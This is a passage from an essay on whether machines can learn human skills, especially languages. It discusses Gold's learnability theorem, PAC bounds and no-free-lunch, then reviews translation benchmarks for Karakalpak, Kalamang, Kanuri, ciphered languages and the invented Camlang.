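If the learner ever stops following us, for example by settling on the unlimited language, we stop adding new calls and repeat the old ones forever. The true language is then finite, and the learner is wrong. If the learner always follows us, it eventually hears calls of every length, so the true language is the unlimited one. But the learner changes its guess infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer. Any infinite language contains a similar chain of growing finite ones, so the argument works for any class of the kind Gold described.

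The proof holds however clever the learner is. As Johnson stresses, it applies to learners with unlimited memory, a preference for simple grammars, or any other strategy, and it applies equally to human listeners. It does depend on the learner receiving no corrections. If somebody told the learner that four repetitions are wrong, it could rule out the unlimited language at once. The proof also depends on the class containing both finite and infinite languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recalls Gold's result that a learner can identify every language in a class whose members are all finite. The learner only has to guess, each time, that the language consists of the sentences it has heard so far.

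### Relaxing Gold's demands

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language in the class contains in full. Once the learner has heard the tell-tale, it can rule out the smaller languages. The unlimited herders' language has no tell-tale, because one of the limited languages also contains any finite set of its calls.

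One way to relax Gold's demands is to allow the learner several guesses at once. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives an example with whole numbers, adapted here to words. Suppose a community has an infinite vocabulary and either uses all of it or avoids exactly one taboo word. A learner with one guess can fail, because whenever it guesses that a word is taboo, the speakers may go on to use it. A learner with two guesses can succeed by always keeping "no taboo" as one guess and using the other to name the first word in the dictionary that it hasn't heard yet. If word 57 is taboo, the first 56 words all eventually turn up, and the second guess settles on 57. But if the community may avoid up to two words, two guesses aren't enough, and for some classes of languages no fixed number is.

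A learner still isn't guaranteed to identify these classes when it hears sentences at random instead of in an order chosen by an adversary. If a learner can identify a class in Gold's sense, its chance of error can fall exponentially as it hears more random sentences. If it can't, and the sentences may come from any probability distribution over the language, Charikar and colleagues report that there is no guarantee its chance of error will shrink to zero, however slowly.

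Restricting the distributions can change the answer. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi described an ideal learner that prefers whichever hypothesis gives the shortest description of what it has heard, and they showed that it can learn any computable language if a computable random process generates the sentences. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) presents a series of similar results and concludes that enough positive evidence makes language acquisition possible under fairly mild conditions. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that Chater and Vitányi's result depends on excluding some possible sources of data and still doesn't make learning every computable language feasible. The objection seems right. No computer can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so nobody could run this ideal learner as a program, and the argument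 from reversed predictions doesn't apply to it.

Changing the learner's task makes the largest difference. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) requires the learner only to produce new sentences in the language, not to name it, and to make no mistakes from some point on. The paper proves that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, even when an adversary chooses the examples. In one case from the paper, the true language contains either all strings or only those of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings can't tell which language it is, and no fixed number of examples is sure to reveal the answer. But it can produce new even-length strings forever without error, because they belong to both languages.

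This is encouraging for a standard based on skills, because speaking a language is more like producing sentences than like naming a grammar. But the learner may keep to an ever narrower part of the language, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out. A visitor who says only sentences sure to be correct hasn't fully learned to speak, and may understand little of what others say. Requiring the learner to cover more of the language makes the task harder. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a range of tasks between generating and identifying, which differ in how much the learner has to cover.

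Gold's standard also differs from what we expect of children. Johnson calls a class of languages "acquirable" if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, would learn something close enough to the right language by about the age of five. He cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.3 million sentences. Gold's learner must get the language exactly right for every possible order of sentences, but it has no time limit, so neither standard implies the other. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't prevent people from making good calculators.

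### How many examples are enough

Gold's model sets no limit on how long learning can take. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced an approach that requires only that the learner is *probably* *approximately* right. Let e be the error rate we'll tolerate and d the tolerated chance of failure. The class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, one of which is true. The learner sees m examples with their correct answers, drawn independently from the same source as the later test questions. It then picks any rule in H that fits them all.

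How could this go wrong? A bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above e, would have to fit all m examples by luck. It fits one example with a probability of at most 1 − e, so it fits them all with a probability of at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × exp(−em). Setting this to be no more than d and solving for m gives

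> m ≥ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d))

Suppose a linguist knows that the grammar of the unnamed village from Smith-Ruiu's essay depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether the verb comes last. This gives 2^20 possible grammars, or about a million. She wants to be 95% sure of judging at least 95% of sentences correctly, so e and d are both 0.05. Then m is at least 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 337.2, so 338 sentences are enough, provided a villager has marked each as acceptable or not.

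That number is small for a million grammars because the bound grows with the logarithm of |H|. Each further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of grammars but adds only about 14 sentences. With 1,000 choices, 13,923 sentences would be enough, although there would be more possible grammars than atoms in the observable universe. Computing time might then be the limit, since the formula doesn't give a way to find a grammar that fits without trying them all.

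The linguist can learn from few examples mainly because she knows H in advance. Suppose she knew only that the rule gives a yes or no to each string of 20 bits. H would then contain all 2^1,048,576 such rules, and the bound would be about 14.5 million examples. But there are only about a million different strings, so she could list all the answers. The bound doesn't show that she could generalise from the strings she has seen to the ones she hasn't.

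### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that without some assumption about the rule, no method of generalising is better than another on average. We can check this by hand for rules that give a 0 or 1 to every string of three bits. There are eight strings and therefore 2^8, or 256, rules. Suppose the learner has seen five of the answers:

> 000 → 0, 001 → 0, 011 → 0, 100 → 1, 110 → 1

The obvious guess is that the answer copies the first bit. For the strings it hasn't seen, 010, 101 and 111, this predicts 0, 1 and 1. A contrary learner predicts the reverse, 1, 0 and 0. Exactly eight of the 256 rules agree with the five known answers, one for each way of filling in the other three:

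| True answers for 010, 101, 111 | "Copy the first bit" gets right | The contrary learner gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Both learners average 1.5 correct predictions out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. Any other set of predictions would do equally well, because for each unseen string half of the eight rules give 0 and half give 1. A more intelligent learner would do no better, and a learner that had seen seven strings instead of five would still have only an even chance of predicting the eighth.

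To do better than chance, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Preferring "copy the first bit" is a bias towards simple rules, and it succeeds only if the true rule is likely to be simple.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that learning can't be general independent of a particular distribution of tasks, and that once the distribution is specified, a claim to general learning is no longer universal. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in much the same way, to argue that true generality isn't feasible. They are right about learning every possible function. But the theorem gives every function equal weight, and nearly all of them are patternless lists that no human has ever learned or wanted to learn. It allows one learner to do better than another on every human skill, provided it does worse on the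 patternless lists. Hassabis had already accepted the need to specialise, so on this point he and LeCun disagree mainly about the word "general".

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) object more directly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation that a machine could reproduce in principle. But they argue that learning it from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required would grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

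Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem they call AI-by-Learning, in which an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation and something a human might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a human a little more often than chance would. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one.

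The proof that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given labelled examples and a guarantee that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her problem. We could use it to produce a program from the labelled examples, then test the program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, one almost certainly wouldn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

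Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", impressive in casual use but far from human behaviour. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what test result could count against their conclusion.

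Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof depends on this wider range because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. It therefore shows that no fast method learns from *every* such distribution, which researchers already knew, and leaves open whether a fast method could learn from the distribution of human behaviour.

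Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. Neural networks learned to do that more than a decade ago. The reasoning would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and records of human behaviour have structure too. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, and people writing sentences mostly follow a grammar. The networks that first did well on ImageNet also had an inductive bias that suited natural images.

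One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those in cryptography, produce output that looks random to anyone without the key. But Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps may be part of the data and make learning much easier. Predicting the coded message without the key would be an unlearnable task, but not an interesting one, and a human would fail at it too.

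Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. He notes that he hasn't proved the opposite, so human behaviour as a whole might still be intractable for machines to learn. But children learn to speak in a few years, from a few million sentences, so learning to speak is feasible for at least one kind of learner. Children have the advantage of brains that evolved over a very long time. If engineers face a serious difficulty, it may be finding a suitable inductive bias, and van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't measure how hard that is.

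### What remains open for human skills

A defender of the learnability definition can't appeal to universality to show that a machine could learn any human skill. The defender also can't claim that the machine learns without bias or that it would succeed with every possible selection of evidence, but humans don't meet either condition. Every skill that a human has learned was learned from finite evidence in less than a lifetime, so no theorem about all learners can show that it is unlearnable.

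Human skills may also form a fairly narrow class, because a language survives only if each generation of children can learn it, and a craft survives only if apprentices can pick it up. Over time, languages and crafts that don't suit human learning biases disappear. A machine with similar biases might therefore learn human skills from similar amounts of evidence, while one with different biases might need much more, even if it had far more memory and computing power than a brain. Researchers can't determine by mathematics alone which kind of machine a given language model is, so they have to teach it skills it hasn't seen and count the examples it needs.

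In such a test, the kind of evidence may matter as much as the amount. A linguist in the village can try out a sentence and see whether speakers reject it. This gives her the negative evidence that Gold's learner never gets, and she can choose her questions to distinguish between the grammars she is still considering. A model that receives only correct sentences has a harder problem, so if it did worse than the linguist, the reason might be that it could not ask questions.

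## Real languages with few written records

Karakalpak has news articles, novels and school textbooks, but developers have had little of it in a form they could use to train translation software. Mamasaidov and Shopulatov (2024), in *Open Language Data Initiative*, released 100,000 sentence pairs for Karakalpak with each of Uzbek, Russian and English, and models they had trained on these pairs. They describe the language as close to Kazakh and Nogai. They found too few sentences with English translations, so they made the English set by translating the Russian sentences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. For testing, two annotators translated 1,012 English sentences into Karakalpak.

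### Scoring a translation

Researchers usually score such tests with a measure called chrF, which compares the letters in a machine's translation with those in a human one. Suppose the human translation is "the dog ate the fish" and the machine produces "the dog eats fish". Without the spaces, the machine's version has 13 pairs of neighbouring letters (th, he, ed and so on) and the human's has 15. Nine pairs match. Precision, P, is the share of the machine's pairs that match, which is 9/13 or 0.69. Recall, R, is the share of the human's pairs that match, which is 9/15 or 0.60. The formula combines the two and gives recall more weight:

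> score = 5PR / (4P + R) = (5 × 0.69 × 0.60) / (4 × 0.69 + 0.60) = 0.62

The full measure averages P and R over runs of one to six letters before combining them. This lowers the score to 0.41, because few of the longer runs match. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and would report 41.

"The fish ate the dog" reverses the meaning but scores 75 on the same test, because most of its runs of letters also occur in the correct sentence. A variant called chrF++ also counts matching words and pairs of words, which is supposed to make it more sensitive to word order. The reversed sentence scores 78 on it. These measures are useful for comparing two systems on the same sentences, but they don't show whether a speaker would understand either system's output.

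### Karakalpak since 2024

Google Translate didn't support Karakalpak when Mamasaidov and Shopulatov ran their tests, so they told it that the sentences were in Uzbek or Kazakh. These are some of their chrF++ scores:

| System | Karakalpak to English | English to Karakalpak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| Their own model, trained with extra Turkic data | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Google Translate, set to Uzbek | 45.5 | not tested |
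| Google Translate, set to Kazakh | 44.6 | not tested |

Claude translated from Karakalpak better than a model built for the purpose, but was much worse at writing it. Its score of 61.4 may partly reflect memorization, since the English originals had been public for about three years and may have been in its training data. Even so, at least one commercial model could probably translate Karakalpak into English fairly well before March 2025, when Smith-Ruiu found ChatGPT unhelpful.

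*TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) uses school exam questions instead of translations. The questions are multiple-choice, nearly all with four options, and cover Karakalpak and several other Turkic languages. In Karakalpak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 75.3% right and GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of 2024, got 70.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from the same year, got 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Claude's scores ranged from 95.6% in physics to 42.2% in Karakalpak language and literature. Someone who knows physics can answer many physics questions by recognising a few terms, but that doesn't help with a question about Karakalpak grammar. The 42.2% is therefore a closer measure of the help that Smith-Ruiu wanted.

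Isbarov and colleagues also found that almost all of the models' answers in Crimean Tatar mixed the language with Turkish. The answers were much like the Turkish that ChatGPT gave Smith-Ruiu as Karakalpak.

In The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu predicted that by 2027 an AI would probably be able to analyse and translate a well-written Karakalpak sentence. At the end of 2026, AI can very likely do the translation, at least into English. Its ability to analyse the sentence is harder to judge, because the latest published scores for Karakalpak appear to be for models from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since. Translation scores can't test his other prediction, that no AI in 2027 would have mastered the emotional resonances that Karakalpak has for one particular five-year-old.

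Newer results suggest that language models still had difficulty writing related languages in early 2026. *No One-Size-Fits-All* (Karpov, 2026) tested translation into five Turkic languages. The best method for Chuvash, the other language Smith-Ruiu complained about, was to give DeepSeek-V3.2 similar sentences as examples, which scored 39.5 on chrF++. A smaller model with further training scored 49.7 for Kazakh and 46.9 for Bashkir.

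Checking such writing still takes native speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, an October 2026 study of Bashkir, compared native speakers' ratings with those of language models acting as judges. The two sets of ratings correlated moderately for grammar (0.46) but not significantly for whether the text was correct Bashkir. On that criterion, the AI judges rated GPT-2, a 2019 model, slightly above YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers gave YandexGPT 3.8 and GPT-2 only 2.3. If AI judges are no better at Karakalpak, a developer who relied on them could announce success in that language too early.

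### Learning Karakalpak and having trained on it

A model that is good at Karakalpak in 2027 may well have trained on the 300,000 sentence pairs that Mamasaidov and Shopulatov released. It would then meet a performance standard for Karakalpak, but we could infer little from its score about how it would handle a language in which nobody had collected sentences.

ChatGPT's failure to use the Karakalpak that Smith-Ruiu had typed in is more relevant to the learnability standard. To repeat that test properly, researchers need a well-documented language that hardly appears in any model's training data.

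### Kalamang and the one-book test

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has few written records. According to Ruder's *True Zero-shot MT*, it has fewer than 200 speakers, is essentially absent from models' training text, and has no close relative with many speakers. The linguist Eline Visser published a dictionary of it in 2020 and a 500-page grammar in 2022. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and others turned this work into a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model gets the grammar, a word list and some sentence pairs in its prompt and must translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

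*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes a test that compared the leading models of the time with a person who didn't speak Kalamang and had the same materials. Both learners therefore had the same evidence E. *Speaking of Language* (2026) compares the task to the work of a documentary linguist with no access to a teacher or speakers. It also reports that a 2024 study extended the method to 16 languages. Given a dictionary and a full grammar, models translated languages such as Kalamang and Chuvash into English with chrF++ scores between 25 and 55, which the paper calls "almost usable".

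What had the models learned from the book? Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the grammar into two parts. One contained its example sentences and words with their English translations, and the other contained the explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024 that could take in the whole book at once, and measured chrF++:

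| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the text, yet they account for almost all of the gain. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues supplied the examples in a tidier format with word-by-word glosses. The explanations helped when Gemini had nothing else, but they also contain Kalamang words, and across all the prompts the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. After controlling for that share, the explanations gave no significant advantage.

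Aycock and colleagues trained a much smaller translation model on the book's sentence pairs, without any grammatical explanations, for an hour on a single graphics chip. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini's 34.4 with the whole book, but only 28.6 for translation into English.

Grammatical information did seem to help Gemini in another experiment, where it had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a copy with some words in the wrong order. It did best when the prompt combined the book's examples with a description of the language's grammatical features taken from a database. Even then, it scored far below its near-perfect result on the same task in English.

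If a grammar's explanations are of little use to a model, then "can learn a language from a grammar" overstates what the model can do, and E should specify translated sentences. Excellent notes on verb endings with only ten translated sentences would not have helped Gemini 1.5 Flash much. A defender of the learnability definition could reasonably say that how a model learns doesn't matter, because a model that can translate after seeing examples has learned something, whether or not it understood the chapter on verbs. But that argument supports only the narrower claim that the model can learn from translated examples.

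Aycock and colleagues also had several criticisms of the original test:

- It has only 50 sentences in each direction, and they are short and easy.
- The human could learn from the test sentences while working through them.
- In Google's later version, the same person, who wasn't fluent, rated both the models' translations and their own.
- The test used chrF instead of chrF++.
- Visser wrote her grammar for linguists, not for people who want to learn the language.

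The criticisms of the human baseline are the most serious for the learnability claim, because a learner who picks up words during the test gets more evidence than the rules allow. The preference for chrF++ matters less, because chrF++ helped so little with the dog and the fish. Aycock and colleagues couldn't fix the underlying problem either. They used no human ratings because they had no realistic way to recruit proficient speakers of Kalamang.

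The models in these experiments are old. In November 2026, *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* still described the best models as unable to translate Kalamang without supplied material. But its figure comes from Tanzer's original study, so it isn't evidence about current models. A better score today would be harder to interpret, because the grammar has been online for years and models may have trained on it. *SIEVE* (2026), an experiment on getting such material into a model's weights, leaves out examples from the test so that they don't leak.

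### What native speakers of Kanuri thought

Kanuri has millions of speakers around Lake Chad but very little digital text, so researchers can do the human check that was missing for Kalamang. In 2025, researchers gave language models different combinations of a Kanuri grammar, a dictionary and translated sentences. They tested the models on health and humanitarian terms and on general vocabulary, then compared the results with native speakers' translations and a human linguist's performance. Native speakers rated the translations for accuracy and fluency.

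Translated sentences helped most, both in the speakers' ratings and in the automatic scores. A grammar alone was better than nothing but wasn't enough. This agrees with the Kalamang result, so chrF's weaknesses probably don't account for how little the explanations helped.

The speakers also found that the models were better at conveying meaning than at producing grammatical Kanuri. L, the level the learner has to reach, therefore needs separate thresholds for meaning and grammar. A clumsy sentence with the right meaning may be enough for a nurse telling a patient how often to take a pill. Smith-Ruiu's definition requires the system to learn to communicate in the language "just as a human linguist might", but it is not obvious how much fluency that includes, since many linguists make plenty of mistakes when they speak the languages they study.

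### Training a model to use what it is given

If models make poor use of material in the prompt, developers might be able to train them to use it better. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from 2025. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries for each of its words, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar.

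They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generated several translations, and a program scored them with chrF. Training made the model more likely to produce translations like those that scored above the group's average. Another copy received ordinary supervised training, which makes the correct translation more probable word by word. Both copies were trained on seven languages from published grammars and on four varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland.

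Šnajdr and colleagues then tested both copies, along with the original model, on Romansh and on five languages from other families: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The average chrF scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Test | Before this training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Romansh varieties used in training | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Two other Romansh varieties | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
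| Five languages from other families | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The copy of the model that received supervised training translated Romansh best, so a performance standard that counted only Romansh would rank it first. But it was the worst at learning new languages from supplied material, worse than the model it came from. Training a model on more skills can evidently make it less able to learn others.

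The copy trained with reinforcement learning used the supplied material rather than relying only on memorised facts about the five languages. Its average fell from 0.27 to 0.12 when Šnajdr and colleagues removed the material. With the material, it translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." The supervised copy wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands."

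They also repeated the reinforcement learning with one kind of material left out of both training and testing. For translation into Kalamang, leaving out the dictionary lowered the score by about 8 points on the 100-point scale, and leaving out the translated sentences lowered it by about 7. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5, so grammar passages helped little even when the model had practice using them.

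This is better evidence for the learnability claim than a high score in Karakalpak would be. The engineers trained the model once and tested the same weights on all five languages, instead of training a separate model for each. But a score of 0.27 is low, no human judged the translations, and results from a model this small may not carry over to the largest ones. The claim also applies only to the trained copy. The original Qwen, given the same dictionary and sentences, scored 0.18.

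### How new is a new language?

The Google Translate results show that a system can be partly prepared for a language it doesn't support, which Smith-Ruiu's follow-up essay overlooks when it describes a system "first encountering Karakalpak". A program with no support for Karakalpak scored about 45 translating it into English, without learning anything new, because it could already translate Uzbek and Kazakh. Gemini scored about 34 on Kalamang after being given an entire grammar. The test sentences differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the ability to translate a closely related language can clearly help more than a grammar of the language itself.

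How well a model translates an unfamiliar language depends on more than family relationship. Mamasaidov and Shopulatov also tested NLLB, a translation model that had not trained on Karakalpak. When translating Karakalpak sentences into English, it scored 32.3 if they labelled the sentences as Uzbek and 23.4 if they labelled them as Kazakh, even though Karakalpak is in the same branch of the language family as Kazakh. The alphabet is probably part of the reason, because the test sentences use Latin letters, as modern Uzbek often does, while most Kazakh text is in Cyrillic.

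A rare script can make a language much less familiar to a model. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) tested three small models on sorting sentences by topic in 20 languages. It estimated each model's prior knowledge of a language by comparing how well the model predicted a text with how well it predicted the English translation. For some languages in rare scripts, such as Santali, the software that prepares text for the model broke nearly every character into separate bytes, and further training on a small set of examples achieved little. Adding one similar sentence and its translation to the prompt often helped more. On average, this raised accuracy by over 22 percentage points where a model's initial accuracy was below 30%, but by less than 7 points where it was higher.

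Researchers also disagree about which languages count as unseen. Šnajdr and colleagues list Guarani as unseen, meaning absent from their own round of training. Aycock and colleagues call it a seen language, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41 when translating it into English with no help. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Translation or Recitation* that exposure during pre-training and overlap between training and test sentences explain a significant part of the differences between published scores for such languages.

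When we claim that a system can learn a language, we should therefore report what it knew at the start, including related languages and scripts, and how much it improved with the new evidence. Using prior knowledge is fair, since a Kazakh speaker who moves to Karakalpakstan has the same advantage. But success with Karakalpak mainly shows that a system can extend its knowledge of Turkic languages, while success with Kalamang shows that it can learn a language without knowing a close relative. The claim about "any" human skill needs both kinds of evidence. Researchers can invent a language to get further from what a model already knows, but then they are no longer testing one that people speak.

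### Which language is the learner supposed to learn?

Romansh raises a different difficulty, which is deciding whether a model has already been trained on a language. Šnajdr and colleagues kept a written variety called Sursilvan out of training to test the model on it. Their training data included Tuatschin, which they describe as a dialect of Sursilvan. They grouped it with the languages from grammar books because its sentences came from that source. Whether the training data included Sursilvan depends on whether Tuatschin counts as Sursilvan, and more facts about the model wouldn't settle that.

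If a system talks perfectly well with villagers who speak something between Karakalpak and a neighbouring language, we can't say whether it has learned to speak Karakalpak. The usual tests avoid this problem by comparing each answer with a standard written translation. But the written standard for Karakalpak is recent. Its Latin alphabet dates from 1995 and was revised in 2009 and 2016, and many people still write in Cyrillic. The 2016 revision replaced some pairs of letters with single accented ones, so a perfect translation in the older spelling would lose points on chrF, a character-matching metric. A villager's own way of saying something could lose points too.

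Smith-Ruiu takes the lack of a boundary as evidence that "Karakalpak" is partly a political creation. That may be right, but the learnability definition can still work, because a skill doesn't need a name. We could define K as understanding twenty particular villagers and speaking so that they understand and accept what is said. Where the villagers' usage differs, any form that some of them use would count. A linguist doing fieldwork learns from particular speakers in much the same way, and can begin before anyone has decided what to call their language.

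Defining K by its speakers means that nobody can run the test without the villagers, which makes it less practical than a test on the 1,012 sentences of standard Karakalpak that anyone can download. Published benchmarks will therefore tend to cover languages that already have dictionaries and spelling rules, and a claim about "any human language" that rests on those benchmarks should be limited to standardised languages.

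## Languages and rule systems made or kept secret for testing

Anything a tester publishes may end up in the training data of the next model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have only been pre-trained, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in the prompt. To be confident that a model has not seen a skill in training, a tester can disguise a known language, generate a new one with a program, ask linguists to invent one, or use problems that are still confidential. Researchers tried all four methods between September 2025 and August 2026, and the results ranged from unusable translations to the equivalent of a gold medal.

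### Disguising a real language

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten well-documented languages, including French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, by replacing their letters. Within a language, each letter always becomes the same other letter. Vowels replace vowels and consonants replace consonants, so the words still look fairly natural. In English, this method might turn "the dog ate the fish" into "kri sem oki kri bulr". They gave each disguised language an invented name and presented it as new in the prompts.

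This method's main advantage is that it makes answers easier to mark. Researchers can reverse the cipher to turn a model's output back into French and have French speakers read it, rather than having to find speakers of a language like Kalamang.

Bafna and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to translate paragraphs into and out of English. The fullest prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the text, three translated examples, notes on the grammar of each word and a short description of the language's word order. Another language model listed the errors in each translation and assigned up to 25 penalty points, and a single critical error was enough for all 25. Even with the fullest prompt, only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those out of English avoided the maximum penalty. The researchers also read samples in four of the languages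 and judged the translations unusable in both directions.

Some errors came from the supplied material. For "firm famous for sausage", GPT-5.1 wrote the disguised French for "farm celebrity for sausage", because the dictionary had given the wrong sense of "firm". A person relying on the same dictionary might have made the same mistake. When Bafna and colleagues used Google Translate to supply a meaning for almost every word, translations into English improved but remained far worse than GPT-5.1's translations from the undisguised languages. Better entries don't fix idioms such as "in other words", which came out as "inside other words".

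A cipher hides a language's vocabulary but leaves most of its grammar intact, so the method can't show how well a model would handle a grammar unlike those of the major languages. It also removes the resemblance to related languages that would help a Spanish speaker learn French. Bafna and colleagues did this deliberately, to isolate learning from scratch. A cipher also disrupts sound patterns such as Turkish vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a suffix match those of the word.

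The guarantee also holds only if the model can't break the cipher. The models Bafna and colleagues checked couldn't, even with step-by-step instructions. But people solve simple letter-substitution puzzles for fun, so testers should repeat the check with each new model.

### Grammars generated by program

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen used a program to generate languages in pairs. Each grammar rule has two halves, one for each language. In a small English-Japanese example, one rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. Other rules pair "open" with "akemasu" and "the box" with "hako wo". Together, the rules turn "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

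In the actual test, both languages consisted of made-up words such as "rizwevjewkas". The model received all the rules and a sentence to translate, but no translated examples. Because the program generates each sentence together with its translation, no human has to mark the answers.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was nearly perfect with the shortest sentences and the smallest grammars, which had as few as 25 rules. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly the size that Petty and colleagues think a human language needs. It also fell noticeably when sentences exceeded 20 words. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word out and copying a word without translating it.

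Some of the effect of sentence length comes from the scoring, which counts a translation as wrong if it contains any mistake. A model that gets each word right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would translate about 90% of ten-word sentences correctly but only about 60% of fifty-word ones. The scoring explains the effect of grammar size less easily.

Differences in word order between the two languages had little effect on accuracy, but the alphabet had a large effect. When the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got every sentence wrong, even with the smallest grammars. The rules were no harder, so the difficulty must have been in producing the unfamiliar character sequences.

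This method gives the tester an unlimited supply of new languages, but the model gets a complete set of rules, with a fixed counterpart for each word, so it doesn't have to infer anything. Conventional software could follow those rules without error, so the test measures how reliably a model carries out a long procedure, which is only part of learning a language. Still, the good results with small grammars show that models can translate from rules and a word list alone, which Aycock and colleagues' work on Kalamang had put in doubt.

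### An invented language

In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on Camlang, a language invented by linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford. The designers took features from real languages, such as vowel harmony from Turkic and consonant changes from Celtic, and combined them in a way no known language does. They wrote a grammar book and a 1,511-entry dictionary.

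Camlang puts a lot of meaning into each word. "Lichéwcymyśür" means "when you are answering" and has seven parts, all changed from their basic forms. A learner therefore has to undo the sound changes before looking anything up.

The test consisted of 47 everyday questions translated into Camlang, each with six possible answers. One of them was "A child wants to survive. What does he need to do?", to which the answer is that he needs to eat. The human participant was a first-year linguistics student at Oxford who had the same grammar book and dictionary as the models. These are the scores, with the models reading both books in the prompt:

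| Learner | Camlang | Same questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.8% | 95.7% |
| o3 | 46.8% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 89.4% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |

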